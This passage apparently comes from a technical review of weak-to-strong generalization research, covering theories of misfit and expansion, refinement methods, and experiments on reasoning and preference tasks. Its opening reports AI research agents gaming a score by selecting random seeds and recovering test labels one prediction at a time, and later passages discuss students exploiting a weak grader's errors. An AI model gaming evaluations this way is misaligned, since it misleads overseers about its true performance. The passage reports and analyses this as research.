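Wen and colleagues at Anthropic treated PGR as a score to maximize. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods on a dataset of chat preferences and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the same problem for a total of 800 agent-hours over five days and reached 0.97, at a cost of about $18,000.

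That figure isn't comparable with the others in this section because the agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, and the scores came from true labels. The researchers acknowledge that the test set had in effect become a validation set. In an extreme case, an agent tried many random seeds, kept the best and used that model to train the next generation. Agents also recovered individual test labels by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score. The researchers caught and disqualified such tricks, but the search still involved selecting by true labels.

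Transfer to new tasks is a better test. In Anthropic's summary of the project, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), one of the two best methods reached 0.94 on checking mathematical answers and 0.47 on checking code. The other reached 0.75 on mathematics but made performance worse on code. Wen and colleagues explain that this second method relies heavily on the student's predictions before any training, which were much weaker for code. This fits the view that the student must already represent the concept. The researchers allowed hyperparameter tuning during the transfer, so these figures are probably somewhat optimistic.

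They also tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger student, using Anthropic's production training system. The method raised the score on a held-out evaluation by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. According to the summary, this was the agents' most effective method, but according to the full report, it was one that had scored 0.78 on the small models. So the best method seems to be untested on a large student. The researchers suspect that they elicited the large model's preferences poorly, since they only asked it to choose between "A" and "B".

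These results provide little evidence about the theories of fine-tuning on weak labels, because many of the methods change the labels or bypass them. One method, which reached 0.75, does use a familiar idea. It trains only on the half of the examples whose weak labels best fit the student's own representation, for instance because similar examples have the same label. Using this method to test expansion would require measuring expansion before and after the selection and scoring the method on fresh data.

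The gap had a different effect in *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025), which proposes a method for aligning models with preferences. A 7-billion-parameter student improved much more with a 7-billion-parameter supervisor than with a 1.5-billion-parameter one. Larger students also improved more, but the 7-billion student had a 3-billion supervisor while the 3-billion student had a 1.5-billion supervisor, so the student's size may not be the reason.

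### What the theories predict

The table assumes that each larger student can express everything the smaller one can. This assumption is convenient for theory, but it may not hold for real language models.

| Theory | Larger student, same supervisor | Weaker supervisor, same student |
|---|---|---|
| Expansion | No prediction, unless consistency on neighbours changes | Gain can grow with the error rate as long as expansion holds |
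| Misfit, for linear students | Gain can rise, then returns to zero | Depends on whether the student can express the new errors |
| Pretraining as a good starting point | Gain appears past a threshold, then levels off | Gain levels off at a lower accuracy |
| Differences between representations | Student falls further behind its ceiling | Gain can peak, as in the two-direction example |
| Noise in the supervisor's own training | Depends on shared directions, not size | Gain grows if the weakness is noise |

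For linear students, the prediction follows from the formula for the gain, which is the part of the supervisor's error that the student can't express minus the part of the truth that it can't express. Suppose these parts are 0.15 and 0.12 for a small student, giving a gain of 0.03; 0.12 and 0.02 for a medium one, giving 0.10; and 0.03 and 0.01 for a large one, giving 0.02. The medium student gains the most because it can express most of the truth but little of the supervisor's error.

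The chess results resemble the last part of this curve, where the ceiling rises but the student can't make use of it. The language results differ because larger students copied fewer errors. A linear theory can accommodate this only if larger models represent the truth more prominently or aren't simply extensions of smaller ones. Both are plausible, but the theory then can't predict the effect of model size without measurements of the representations.

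Expansion leaves the most room for interpretation. If a fully consistent student corrects 80% of the supervisor's wrong labels and keeps all the correct ones, it gains 8 points of accuracy over the supervisor when the supervisor errs on 10% of examples, and 24 points when it errs on 30%. In practice, a weaker supervisor may also fail on more paraphrases, which lowers expansion. Burns and colleagues had the student rephrase its inputs and added a loss that rewarded consistent answers, but found no improvement on a selection of language datasets. This counts against a simple version of the theory in which inconsistency limits the gain. But they don't report whether consistency rose or how much expansion there was, so the experiment isn't a proper test of the theory.

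Some theories predict a gain even when supervisor and student have the same capacity. In *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), both initially fit the same class of linear functions without regularization. The student learns nothing with very few weak labels and reproduces its supervisor exactly with enough of them, so any gain must occur between these extremes. The paper cites large experiments on distillation, in which one model trains on another's outputs, where adding more labels eventually eliminated the gain even when the capacity gap was large. The effect of the gap may therefore depend on the number of weak labels, so experimenters should repeat the comparison with several dataset sizes.

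The supervisor's tuning also affects how much the student can gain. *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (2026) studies whether a student's error can fall at a faster rate than its supervisor's as the amount of data grows. The models are linear, with fixed random features and a penalty on large weights. If the supervisor is optimally tuned, the student can't improve the rate. If the supervisor is badly tuned and its error is mostly variance, a student with the right size and penalty always can. If its error is mostly bias, the student can do so only in some settings. An experimenter who tunes the student carefully and the supervisor carelessly could create a gain unrelated to capability, so both need the same tuning effort at every size.

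None of the theories covers the confidence loss, because its targets change as the student learns, whereas the theorems compare a student with fixed labels.

### Why task families differ

Burns and colleagues list the difference between language classification and preferences as an open question. Each theory could explain it, for example by less expansion, more learnable errors or a less available concept, but nobody has measured all of these quantities on the three task families and checked which of them predicts the ranking.

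The label formats and training schedules also differed between the families. An experimenter could test how much this matters by recasting each chess puzzle as a yes-or-no question about whether a given move is best, using soft labels, and training on the same schedule as the language tasks. If PGR still fell as the student grew, the task itself would be the more likely cause.

On the preference task, extra training on unlabelled dialogue and a stopping point chosen with true labels raised PGR to about 30–40%, which is competitive with the other tasks. Part of the earlier poor result therefore came from overtraining and from how readily the student could use the concept.

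For chess, there is another possible explanation that theories about label errors ignore. Models fine-tuned only on correct solutions to easy puzzles improved on average, but on hard puzzles they did about as well as without fine-tuning or slightly worse. A weak chess supervisor's correct labels are probably concentrated on easy puzzles too, so a student might lose some of its skill on hard puzzles without copying any of the supervisor's mistakes. Scoring easy and hard puzzles separately would show whether this happens.

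Changing the task can also make the training and test data differ in distribution. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) found that ordinary weak-to-strong training often made students worse than their supervisors under such shifts. Their method, which learns how much weight to give each of several supervisors, beat the alternatives by over 30% on shifted tasks that included images, text classification and preferences. These results add to the earlier concern that the near-universal gains in the standard experiment depend on its random split. A study that varies the task family should report shifted and unshifted test sets separately, since a combined score could hide a loss on either.

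### Seeds, paired tests and tasks with no gain

The best of ten seeds is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. If accuracy has a standard deviation of 1.5 points across seeds and the gap is 10 points, reporting the best seed instead of the mean adds about 23 points to PGR. The experimenter should fix the number of seeds in advance and use the same number for every method.

Two methods should be compared on the same datasets, with the same weak labels, test examples and seeds. Averaging over seeds then gives one difference per dataset. The experimenter should choose the statistical test before seeing these differences, and should plot all of them. Twenty datasets with four student sizes produce 80 results, but results from the same dataset are not independent, and treating them as if they were would overstate the evidence. For a claim about the capability gap, it is better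 to estimate one slope per dataset and test whether the slopes tend to be positive. Related datasets also provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated ones. EleutherAI's collection, for instance, contains SciQ twice, with and without the supporting text.

Leaving out a task is reasonable if the supervisor already matches the ceiling, as on the four datasets that EleutherAI excluded. The rule for excluding tasks should depend only on the supervisor and the ceiling, and the experimenter should apply it before training any student. Removing tasks because the student didn't improve would make every theory that predicts a gain look correct. Tasks with a real gap between supervisor and ceiling but no gain for the student are the most useful for comparing theories, so the experimenter should measure expansion, misfit and probe accuracy on them as well as on the successes. If a task with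 no gain has as much expansion and as accurate a probe as the tasks with large gains, neither expansion nor probe accuracy is enough to explain the difference.

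## Testing reasoning, generation and preference tasks

In most experiments so far, a label is a number or one of a few classes. When a student learns to solve mathematics problems or reply to users, each label is a text, often hundreds of tokens long (tokens are the words and word fragments a language model outputs one at a time). Misfit, expansion and linear availability need new definitions for such labels, and the results for classes may not hold.

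### Why classification results may not carry over

A yes/no question has one right label and one wrong one, whereas a mathematics problem has many correct solutions, which differ in wording and method, and far more wrong ones. A student can therefore write a different solution from its supervisor's on every problem without correcting any of the supervisor's mistakes.

Errors also compound across steps. Suppose a supervisor gets each step right 90% of the time and its student 95%, independently of the other steps. On eight-step problems, the supervisor solves 43% and the student 66%. A gain of 5 points per step becomes 23 points in final answers, so gains per token, per step and per answer are not comparable.

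A correct final answer can also follow from wrong reasoning, for instance when two mistakes cancel. *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* compares two students trained on the same questions with the same final answers. One learned from the weak model's solutions and the other from solutions that the strong model had written. The second student was generally more accurate, which the paper attributes to more accurate steps and possibly to the format of the solutions. An experimenter who checks only the final answers of the weak labels can therefore overestimate their quality.

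### Misfit between two distributions over texts

Let $s(y|x)$ and $w(y|x)$ be the probabilities that the student and the supervisor give to a complete text $y$ in response to $x$. If each possible text counts as a class, the misfit that goes with the classification theorem of Mulgund and Pabbaraju is

$$\text{KL}(s\|w) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim s}\left[\log\frac{s(y|x)}{w(y|x)}\right] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim s}\sum_t \text{KL}\big(s(\cdot|x,y_{<t})\,\|\,w(\cdot|x,y_{<t})\big)$$

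The first form is the sequence-level KL. To estimate it, the experimenter samples answers from the student, scores them with both models and averages the difference in log probability. The second form sums token-level divergences. It usually gives a less noisy estimate, but both models have to split text into the same tokens, which models from different families often don't. The partial texts $y_{<t}$ must come from the student's own answers. Token-level KL on the supervisor's answers is a different quantity, which the theorem doesn't cover.

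The theorem's guarantee is too loose to be useful for generated text, because its error term grows with $\sqrt{c/k}$ for $c$ classes and $k$ heads. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens gives about a billion possible two-token answers, each a separate class, so with 100 heads this factor is about 3,200. Comparing misfit with gain on generated text therefore tests whether the relation between them extends beyond the proof.

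Differences in wording also count as misfit. Suppose both models always answer correctly and use one of two phrasings. The student uses each half the time, while the supervisor uses the first 90% of the time. The misfit is 0.51, but the gain in accuracy is zero. Splitting the misfit into two parts helps:

$$\text{KL over texts} = \text{KL over final answers} + \text{average KL over texts with the same final answer}$$

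The experimenter can estimate the first part by drawing, say, 50 solutions per question from each model and counting the final answers. This part is closer to what an accuracy score measures. But training acts on whole texts, so a student might meet all the theorem's conditions for texts and still gain less than the misfit over final answers. Counting fails when the student gives an answer that never appears among the supervisor's samples, because the estimated divergence is then infinite.

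With one answer per question, the simplest measure of disagreement is the rate $D$ at which the student's and supervisor's final answers differ. The earlier formula for more than two classes still applies, so the student's gain in accuracy over the supervisor is $D(p-r)$, where $p$ and $r$ are the shares of disagreements in which the student and the supervisor, respectively, are right.

### Neighbourhoods of solutions and probes for correctness

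The expansion argument requires neighbours with the same true label. Paraphrases of a mathematics problem qualify because they have the same answer, but versions with different numbers don't. The theory is also stated for large classes of inputs that share a label, whereas few open questions in a dataset share an answer. As a practical substitute, experimenters can take each question that the supervisor gets wrong and record the share of its paraphrases that the supervisor gets right, and how often the student's final answer stays the same across them.

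Another option is to turn the generation task into a checking task, where the input is a question with a proposed solution and the label is "correct" or "incorrect". This restores two large classes. The neighbours of a solution are rewordings that preserve every step. Two solutions that share only their first steps are not neighbours, because one may be right and the other wrong.

To test linear availability, an experimenter can use the same question-solution pairs to train a probe that predicts whether a solution is correct from the student's activations at the end of it. The best measure is how often the probe ranks a correct solution above an incorrect one for the same question, because a probe scored across questions could do well just by detecting which questions are easy. The earlier controls for probes still apply, and the experimenter should also compare the probe with a classifier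 that uses only the solution's length and format.

A student may be able to recognize a correct solution but not write one. Pass@$k$, the share of questions for which at least one of $k$ sampled answers is right, measures the ability to write correct solutions, though on multiple-choice questions it mostly measures guessing. If a student solves a problem 2% of the time, the chance of at least one success is 18% in 10 samples and 87% in 100. Training that selects among the student's own answers can then draw on correct ones, but not if the chance of success is practically zero.

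### Learning a behaviour without the supervisor's faults

In *A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization*, Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2025) argue that fine-tuning on weak outputs transfers the supervisor's faults along with the intended behaviour. In one experiment, small models answer questions in a pirate's voice and get some facts wrong. The large model should learn the voice but keep its own knowledge.

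In their theory, the student starts as a mixture of behaviours, or concepts. Each concept is a linear function, and the student should end up using only one of them, with coefficients $\beta_*$. The supervisor demonstrates the right concept but with the wrong coefficients, $\beta_w$. Fine-tuning also keeps the student near its starting point $\beta_0$, the average of its concepts, with a strength $\eta$. Given plenty of data, the student ends up near

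$$\frac{\beta_w + \eta\,\beta_0}{1+\eta}$$

Since both $\beta_w$ and $\beta_0$ are wrong, their weighted average generally doesn't reach $\beta_*$.

This means the student can't be perfect, but it can still improve on the supervisor. Suppose there are five equally common concepts at right angles to each other, each of length 1, and error is the squared distance from $\beta_*$. The starting point then has an error of 0.8. If $\beta_w$ is $\beta_*$ plus an error of 0.5 in a direction at right angles to every concept, a student with $\eta = 0.625$ has an error of 0.31, which is 0.19 less than the supervisor's. If $\beta_w$ is instead $0.8\beta_*$, the supervisor's error is 0.04 and any pull towards the starting point makes the student worse. The limit also applies only to systematic faults. If the supervisor's outputs are noisy but right on average, a student without the pull still converges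 to the truth, though it needs more data.

Somerstep and colleagues propose having the strong model refine the labels instead. Before any fine-tuning, the experimenter puts a few weakly labelled examples into the strong model's prompt and asks it to answer new questions. The experimenter then fine-tunes the model on its own answers. The examples indicate which behaviour is wanted, while the content of the answers comes from the strong model.

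In an idealized version, the refined labels are the weighted average of the student's concepts that most closely matches the weak labels. By the same projection argument as before, the refined labels must improve on the weak ones under squared error by at least the misfit between the two. Realizability now means that the desired behaviour is one of the student's concepts or a mixture of them. In the example with a supervisor error of 0.5, the refined labels have no error, so the gain equals the misfit.

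A language model that reads examples in its prompt only approximates this. The paper proves that, in this case, the error from choosing wrong concepts shrinks exponentially with the number of examples, at a rate of $a^2/(36\sigma^2)$, where $a = \beta_*\cdot\beta_w$ and $\sigma^2$ is the noise in the answers. With $a = 0.8$ and $\sigma^2 = 1$, five examples lower the bound by only about 9%. The experiments used five examples for personas, three for GSM8K and two for MATH, which is too few to test this rate.

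### Results on personas, mathematics and explanations

For the persona task, GPT-4o graded answers to 100 questions from each of two benchmarks. It scored each answer ten times for content and style, on a scale from 1 to 10. The table shows GPT-4o-mini's scores as a student, averaged over four small supervisors.

| Training method | TruthfulQA, content | TruthfulQA, style | AlpacaEval, content | AlpacaEval, style |
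|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refined labels | 7.3 | 7.3 | 8.2 | 5.7 |
| Bootstrapping through GPT-3.5-Turbo | 3.8 | 7.3 | 5.2 | 7.0 |
| Weak answer and own answer for each question | 6.9 | 3.8 | 8.1 | 2.8 |

The last row stands in for the confidence loss, which the researchers couldn't apply because OpenAI doesn't give access to the models' weights. Bootstrapping transferred the style but damaged the content, as the theory predicts for training on weak outputs. Refinement preserved the content but weakened the style somewhat on AlpacaEval. The two scores partly overlap, though. The instructions to GPT-4o counted helpfulness, depth and creativity as content, along with accuracy, so a short reply full of pirate jokes could lose content points without containing any false statement.

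A smaller experiment on how often models write about women gives clearer numbers. The training data were short biographies of 52 famous women in male-dominated jobs, into which a language model had inserted factual errors. Fine-tuning GPT-4o-mini on them lowered its accuracy score from 8.76 to 6.81, while the share of its stories about women rose from 92% to 100%. When the model corrected the biographies before training on them, accuracy was 8.77 and the share was 98%. But the errors were planted rather than genuine mistakes by a weak model, and the accuracy test asked about the same 52 women. The drop may therefore reflect false facts the student memorized about them rather than a general loss of accuracy.

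On GSM8K and MATH, training on weak solutions often made GPT-3.5-Turbo substantially worse, while training on refined solutions improved it. GPT-4o-mini gained little even from refined solutions. GPT-4o again served as judge, giving credit only if both the answer and the reasoning matched the reference. The task of explaining science through analogies produced the same pattern as the persona task. Style scores also improved in a variant where the strong model summarized the supervisor's style in one sentence and then followed that summary.

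Somerstep and colleagues argue that weak-to-strong generalization has occurred only if the student beats the same strong model without weak supervision. They criticize Burns and colleagues for not making this comparison, although the original paper did make it for chess and, with examples in the prompt, for seven language datasets. Most of the theories, however, predict only that the student will beat its supervisor.

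### What refinement leaves uncorrected

In a later paper, Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025), in *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*, found a limit to their own remedy. If $q(k'|x)$ is the true share of concept $k'$, the share of concept $k$ in the refined labels is

$$\hat q(k|x) = \sum_{k'} q(k'|x)\,P(k\,|\,x,k')$$

where $P(k|x,k')$ is the probability that the strong model infers concept $k$ from examples of $k'$. Suppose the examples all show a pirate and the strong model recognizes this 90% of the time. The other 10% of refined labels are then in some other voice, and refining labels for more questions leaves that share unchanged. Adding examples to each prompt could reduce it. The earlier theorem lets the number of examples per prompt grow, so the two results are compatible.

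The later paper also describes a procedure that does converge to the truth. It separately estimates the concepts in the strong and weak models' outputs, matches them, and combines the strong model's version of each concept with the frequencies found in the weak data. The procedure requires that the concepts are distinguishable and that each weak concept is closer to its own counterpart than to any other. Somerstep and colleagues call it idealized and doubt it is practical for tasks such as mathematical reasoning.

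The researchers tried a simple version with GPT-4o-mini on the persona task. They grouped samples from the strong model into clusters, picked the cluster most similar to the weak answers and fine-tuned on it. The student learned the persona and stayed accurate, whereas refinement transferred the persona only partly and training on the weak answers reduced accuracy. However, the setup assumes that the strong model's samples already include the desired persona. For a new task, the experimenter would first have to sample the strong model before fine-tuning and count how often the desired behaviour appears, because if it never appears, there is no cluster to select.

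### Mathematics with a much weaker supervisor

*Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* was an early attempt to extend the experiment beyond classification, with Llama 2 70B as the student. In one run, the supervisor, Gemma 2B, solved 25.2% of the GSM8K test problems. When trained on all of Gemma's solutions, the student solved only 29.0%.

In the paper's method, the strong model also solves the training questions, with four of the weak model's solutions in its prompt as examples. The method then keeps only the questions on which both models reach the same final answer. After two rounds of training on the solutions to these questions, the best student reached 60.1%, and the version chosen for further training reached 56.0%.

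The untrained strong model already scored 56.5% with the four weak examples in its prompt, so this large improvement may not reflect what the student learns from weak labels. With better examples, prompting gave 64.1% and training on the filtered answers 64.8%. The student could evidently solve most of these problems before any fine-tuning, and imitating the weak solutions suppressed that ability. This is good evidence that already having an ability isn't enough when training pushes the student to copy.

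Filtering by agreement assumes that the supervisor and student rarely give the same wrong answer, which is easy to check. Suppose the supervisor is right on 25% of questions and the student on 56%, independently, so both are right on 14%. If they also share a wrong answer on 5%, then 74% of the labels that pass the filter are correct. If shared wrong answers are as common as shared right ones, only 50% are correct. The experimenter should therefore report the accuracy of the labels that remain, and ideally also check a sample of the reasoning.

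On the harder MATH problems, the student trained on all of Gemma's solutions scored 10.0%, below the supervisor's 11.6%. That is 50 correct answers against 58 out of 500, too small a difference to show that the student was worse. Still, the student didn't outscore its supervisor despite having 35 times as many parameters.

In a second stage, the student learned from the weak model's mistakes through direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes preferred answers more probable relative to rejected ones. If the weak answer differed from the student's most frequent answer, the weak solution became the rejected one. With Llama 2 7B as supervisor, this raised accuracy on GSM8K from 62.6% to 66.2%. When both solutions in each pair came from the student, accuracy was 62.4%.

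This comparison is close to a break test, because the student and the training method stayed the same. It suggests that the weak model's solutions contain information that the student's own samples lack. Style could also explain the result, since a student can learn to tell the two models' writing apart without learning any mathematics. Rewriting the weak solutions in the student's style, while keeping their errors, would distinguish between the two explanations.

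The second stage was less reliable on harder problems. On MATH, DPO lowered accuracy by 1.4 to 2.6 points with each of the three supervisors, while a related method, ORPO, raised it by 1.0 to 2.2 points. On OlympicArena, a set of difficult competition problems, Llama 3 70B reached 15.7% under the full method and 12.5% when trained on all the weak solutions, a difference of ten correct answers on the 313-question test.

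### Failed attempts and weak rewards

Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories*, extended the experiment to tasks that take many actions: shopping on a simulated website (WebShop), running science experiments (ScienceWorld) and doing household chores (ALFWorld). Llama 2 7B, the supervisor, attempted each task several times. The researchers merged attempts that began with the same actions into a tree and, at each fork, used the higher-scoring branch as the preferred continuation for DPO. A second method searched the tree for the best path and trained the student, Llama 2 13B, to imitate it.

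| Average reward | WebShop | ScienceWorld | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | 47.1 | 41.2 | 44.8 |
| Student, preferences at forks | 53.2 | 55.4 | 56.0 |
| Student, best paths | 56.9 | 58.2 | 57.5 |
| Same large model, expert demonstrations | 51.0 | 53.6 | 51.5 |
| Ceiling, expert demonstrations and DPO | 58.3 | 56.9 | 59.0 |

Students that learned from a weaker model's attempts thus beat the same model trained on expert demonstrations. But the scores in the tree came from the simulated environments, which measure true success. In a classification task, this would amount to telling the student which weak labels are correct. The results show that failed attempts are useful when they are reliably identified as failures, but not that a student can correct undetected mistakes.

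The paper's theorem adds little support. It puts the student's expected score at a better policy's score minus an error term that shrinks with more pairs. The proof assumes that such a policy exists, that it ranks every pair correctly, and that fitting the pairs better also improves the true score.

One experiment is relevant to the assumption that forks are especially informative. On ALFWorld, Llama 3 8B scored 59.7 after training on expert demonstrations, 60.4 with randomly paired attempts and 61.9 with pairs from forks. Running many new continuations from both branches of each fork would test the assumption directly, by measuring how often the preferred branch leads to better results.

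In reinforcement learning with a weak reward signal, no environment provides the true score. The student writes solutions, a weaker model grades them, and training makes highly graded solutions more likely. The misfit theorems don't apply, because they assume fixed inputs and labels, while here the student's outputs determine which of the grader's errors matter. The reward errors that Egashira and colleagues planted did lasting harm when the model could earn reward by adopting them, but this doesn't show how many such errors a real weak grader makes.

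An experimenter can test whether the student has learned the grader's errors by sampling the student's solutions at every checkpoint and recording the average grade, the true accuracy and the share of wrong solutions that the grader accepts. The student has learned the grader's errors if the grades keep rising while accuracy falls and the grader accepts a growing share of wrong solutions.

### Preferences as labels

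In a preference task, each example is a prompt with two replies, $a$ and $b$. A reward model gives each reply a score $r$, and the probability that it assigns to $a$ being better is

$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(a)-r(b))}}$$

In weak-to-strong training, a small reward model learns from human choices and then labels new pairs for a larger one. Burns and colleagues used this setup. The task is ordinary two-class classification, so misfit, probes and agreement rates apply without changes. The experimenter has to compare probabilities rather than raw scores, because adding a constant to both scores for a prompt does not change the probabilities.

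If the student instead learns to write replies that the weak reward model scores highly, the labels' accuracy on ordinary pairs can be misleading. Suppose 5% of a model's replies contain an invented source, and the reward model always scores these above honest replies but otherwise ranks pairs correctly. It then errs on only 9.5% of random pairs. But if the model writes 16 replies to each prompt and the reward model selects the one it scores highest, 56% of the selected replies contain an invented source. The experimenter therefore has to measure the reward model's accuracy on the trained student's replies as well.

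Mulgund and Pabbaraju tested misfit on four of the five text datasets in the code that OpenAI released with the original paper. They excluded the fifth, the preference dataset HH-RLHF, because the published results on it were extremely noisy and no model seemed to do better than random guessing. This is a sensible reason, but it means that their evidence on text for the relation between misfit and gain doesn't extend to preferences.

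The dataset itself is usable. Student models trained by Xu and colleagues reached 66–71% accuracy on it, scored against the recorded human preferences. But disagreement between people makes small gains hard to detect. Suppose each recorded choice matches the majority's preference 75% of the time, independently of the models' errors. A model that predicts the majority's preference with accuracy $A$ has a measured accuracy of $0.25 + 0.5A$. A real gain of 10 points appears as 5, and detecting it takes about four times as many test examples. Collecting several human judgements per pair and scoring against the majority would reduce the problem.

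The meaning of a preference result depends on the judge. For HH-RLHF, the student's score measures its agreement with the recorded human choices. In the persona experiments, GPT-4o scored the student's own replies against written criteria. A language model can share a student's preferences or mistakes, so people who don't know which method produced each reply should check a sample of its scores.

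### Which results test a theory

None of the experiments on generated text in this section measured misfit or expansion. The table lists which are still relevant to a theoretical assumption or prediction, and what additional measurement would make each a better test.

| Result | What it bears on | Measurement to add |
|---|---|---|
| Training on weak outputs transferred style and damaged content (Somerstep and colleagues) | The prediction that systematic faults transfer | How often the untrained student shows the desired behaviour |
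| Prompting did about as well as filtered training (*Weak-to-Strong Reasoning*) | Whether the ability was available before training | A correctness probe and pass@$k$ for each task |
| The weak model's solutions helped more than the student's own (*Weak-to-Strong Reasoning*) | Whether weak errors are informative | The same comparison with matched writing style |
| Pairs from forks beat random pairs (Ye and colleagues) | Whether forks isolate the decisive action | True results of new continuations from each branch |
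| Best paths through the tree beat expert demonstrations (Ye and colleagues) | None, only a better score | The same training with scores from a weak model |
| The full method beat training on all weak solutions on OlympicArena (*Weak-to-Strong Reasoning*) | None, only a better score | More questions, and each training stage tested separately |

GSM8K would be a good place to measure the theoretical quantities, because a program can check the final answers and many models can solve some of the problems. An experimenter could train several students on the same weak solutions and record each student's misfit over final answers, the consistency of its answers across paraphrases, and its pass@$k$ before training. Using each quantity to rank the students by expected gain before scoring them would show whether any of the theories can predict gains on generated text.

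## Measuring the assumptions when no one can check the answers

Weak-to-strong training is most relevant to tasks where nobody can check the answers, unlike school arithmetic, which a program can check. When the answers can't be checked, an experimenter can still compare the weak and strong models' predictions and activations. The table lists which quantities need true labels.

| Quantity | Needs true labels? | Comment |
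|---|---|---|
| Misfit, including the disagreement rate $D$ | No | |
| Student's consistency across paraphrases | No | Someone has to confirm that the paraphrases keep the meaning |
| Overlap between the two models' representations | No | Tuning the metric's settings does |
| Overlap density | No | Confirming the detected patterns does |
| Total fit to the weak labels | No | |
| Gain, strong ceiling and PGR | Yes | |
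| Probe accuracy | Yes | |
| Realizability | Yes | |
| Split into correctly and wrongly labelled examples | Yes | |
| Expansion | Yes | Depends on that split |
| Learnability of the supervisor's errors | Yes | Depends on that split |
| Overfitting regime | Yes | Depends on that split |
| Share of disagreements that the student wins, $p$ | Yes | A random sample is enough |

### Checking assumptions without true labels

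On a superhuman task, an experimenter could directly check only the conditions on the models and their training. The student's design determines whether convexity holds, and the training loss shows whether the student is close to a minimum. The experimenter can also test whether the student answers paraphrases consistently. Realizability, linear availability and the overfitting regime depend on the correct answers, so they have to be inferred from other tasks.

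Expansion can be partly measured without true labels. If a supervisor gives two paraphrases of a yes/no question different labels, exactly one label is wrong, even if nobody knows which. Suppose this happens for 6% of pairs, and in half of those, or 3% of all pairs, the first text has the wrong label and its paraphrase the right one. If the supervisor's error rate is 5%, a wrongly labelled text has a correctly labelled paraphrase 60% of the time. If the error rate is 30%, the figure is only 10%. Counting disagreements doesn't show which error rate is correct, because it misses the errors that the supervisor repeats on every paraphrase.

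Other measurements that don't need labels can bound the student's accuracy gain over its supervisor and its error rate. With two classes, the gain is $D(2p-1)$, where $D$ is the fraction of examples on which the two disagree and $p$ is the fraction of those on which the student is right. A student that disagrees with its supervisor on 4% of examples therefore can't be more than 4 points better or worse. If the student changes its answer on 12% of paraphrase pairs, at least one answer in each of those pairs is wrong, so its average error rate across all the paired texts is at least 6%.

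The representation metric of Xue and colleagues needs no labels once the experimenter has chosen its settings, but the right settings are not obvious. The variance threshold for the supervisors was 0.1 in the molecular experiment and 0.001 in the embedding-model experiment. An experimenter would have to choose the settings on tasks with known answers and keep them fixed for the task without known answers.

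Burns and colleagues suggest three properties that may be measurable without true labels. The student should disagree with the supervisor when the supervisor is wrong, should not have to change much in training, and should give consistent answers. However, a student that predicted what a careful human expert would say could also disagree with an ordinary labeller, need little training and be consistent. Measuring these properties can therefore expose a bad student, but it can't show whether a student that has them is giving true answers or imitating people well.

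### Answers already present in the pretraining data

Burns and colleagues name two differences between their experiment and the supervision of superhuman models. They call the first pretraining leakage. People wrote much of the text that today's student models learn from, and that text probably contains answers to questions like those in the test tasks. Burns and colleagues consider it highly likely, for example, that the GPT-4 models had seen simple science questions similar to those in SciQ. A superhuman model may instead learn some of its abilities through reinforcement learning or self-supervised learning, without seeing them demonstrated, and those abilities may be harder to elicit.

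An experimenter could measure the effect of leakage by continuing to pretrain two copies of a student on documents about the same subjects. Only one copy's documents would contain correct answers to questions like those in the test. Both copies would then train on the same weak labels. If the gain were 9 points with the answers and 5 without, leakage would account for 4 of the 9 points. The same design could test a conjecture by Burns and colleagues that leakage helps prompting more than fine-tuning.

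A chess experiment could test whether weak labels are less effective at eliciting abilities that a model never saw people demonstrate. One student would learn from human games and another from self-play, until both had the same strong ceiling. If the self-play student gained less from the same weak labels, that would support the concern about latent abilities.

Burns and colleagues avoided leaked labels in one experiment, described earlier, in which AlexNet supervised two frozen image models. Neither student had seen classification labels in pretraining, yet both outperformed AlexNet. Gains are therefore possible without leaked labels, at least for linear heads on images. The experiment doesn't measure how much leakage raises gains on language tasks, because it has no matching student that had seen the labels.

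In the theory of Yao and colleagues, a gain also appears without leakage, because the pretraining stage uses only unlabelled inputs. Before fine-tuning begins, the weak labels only determine which end of the pretrained direction is positive. Their experiments with language model checkpoints are less informative about leakage, because later checkpoints have both better representations and more exposure to human answers, and either could explain the gains.

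With existing models, an experimenter could compare gains on questions that show signs of leakage with gains on questions that don't. *Simulating Training Data Leakage in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for LLM Evaluation* (2025) looks for such signs with a method based on n-grams, or short sequences of words. Models generally did better on the flagged questions. The findings agree with earlier evidence of possible leakage in the Qwen models, which many weak-to-strong experiments use.

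The paper's weak definition of leakage includes every flagged question, while its strong definition includes only those the model also answers correctly. The strong definition biases comparisons. Suppose a model answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly, and the detector flags 200 at random. Removing the 160 flagged questions that the model got right lowers its accuracy from 80% to about 76%, although leakage had no effect. A weak-to-strong comparison should therefore use the weak definition. It should also match flagged and unflagged questions by difficulty, because widely discussed facts are easier and more likely to appear in pretraining text.

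### Human errors that are easier to imitate

The second difference is imitation saliency, or how easily students can copy their supervisors' errors. Burns and colleagues expect future models to predict people's answers very well, mistakes included, but today's students were not pretrained to predict the mistakes of small language models. They also cite distillation research that found that models have surprising difficulty matching another model's predictions, even with enough capacity. Today's students may therefore avoid their supervisors' errors partly because those errors are unusually hard to copy.

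The experiment that added the supervisor's verdict to every prompt tested an extreme case, and the gain almost disappeared. To measure intermediate cases, an experimenter could teach the student about its supervisor in advance:

1. Continue pretraining copies of the student on 0, 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 of the supervisor's answers to other questions, marked as that model's answers.
2. Give control copies the same number of equally accurate answers, with the errors placed at random.
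3. Ask each copy to predict the supervisor's answers to new questions, and record how many errors it predicts.
4. Train all copies on the same weak labels and compare their gains and the share of errors they copy.

If gains fall as the student gets better at predicting the supervisor's errors, but don't fall in the control copies, the slope of the decline measures the effect of imitation saliency.

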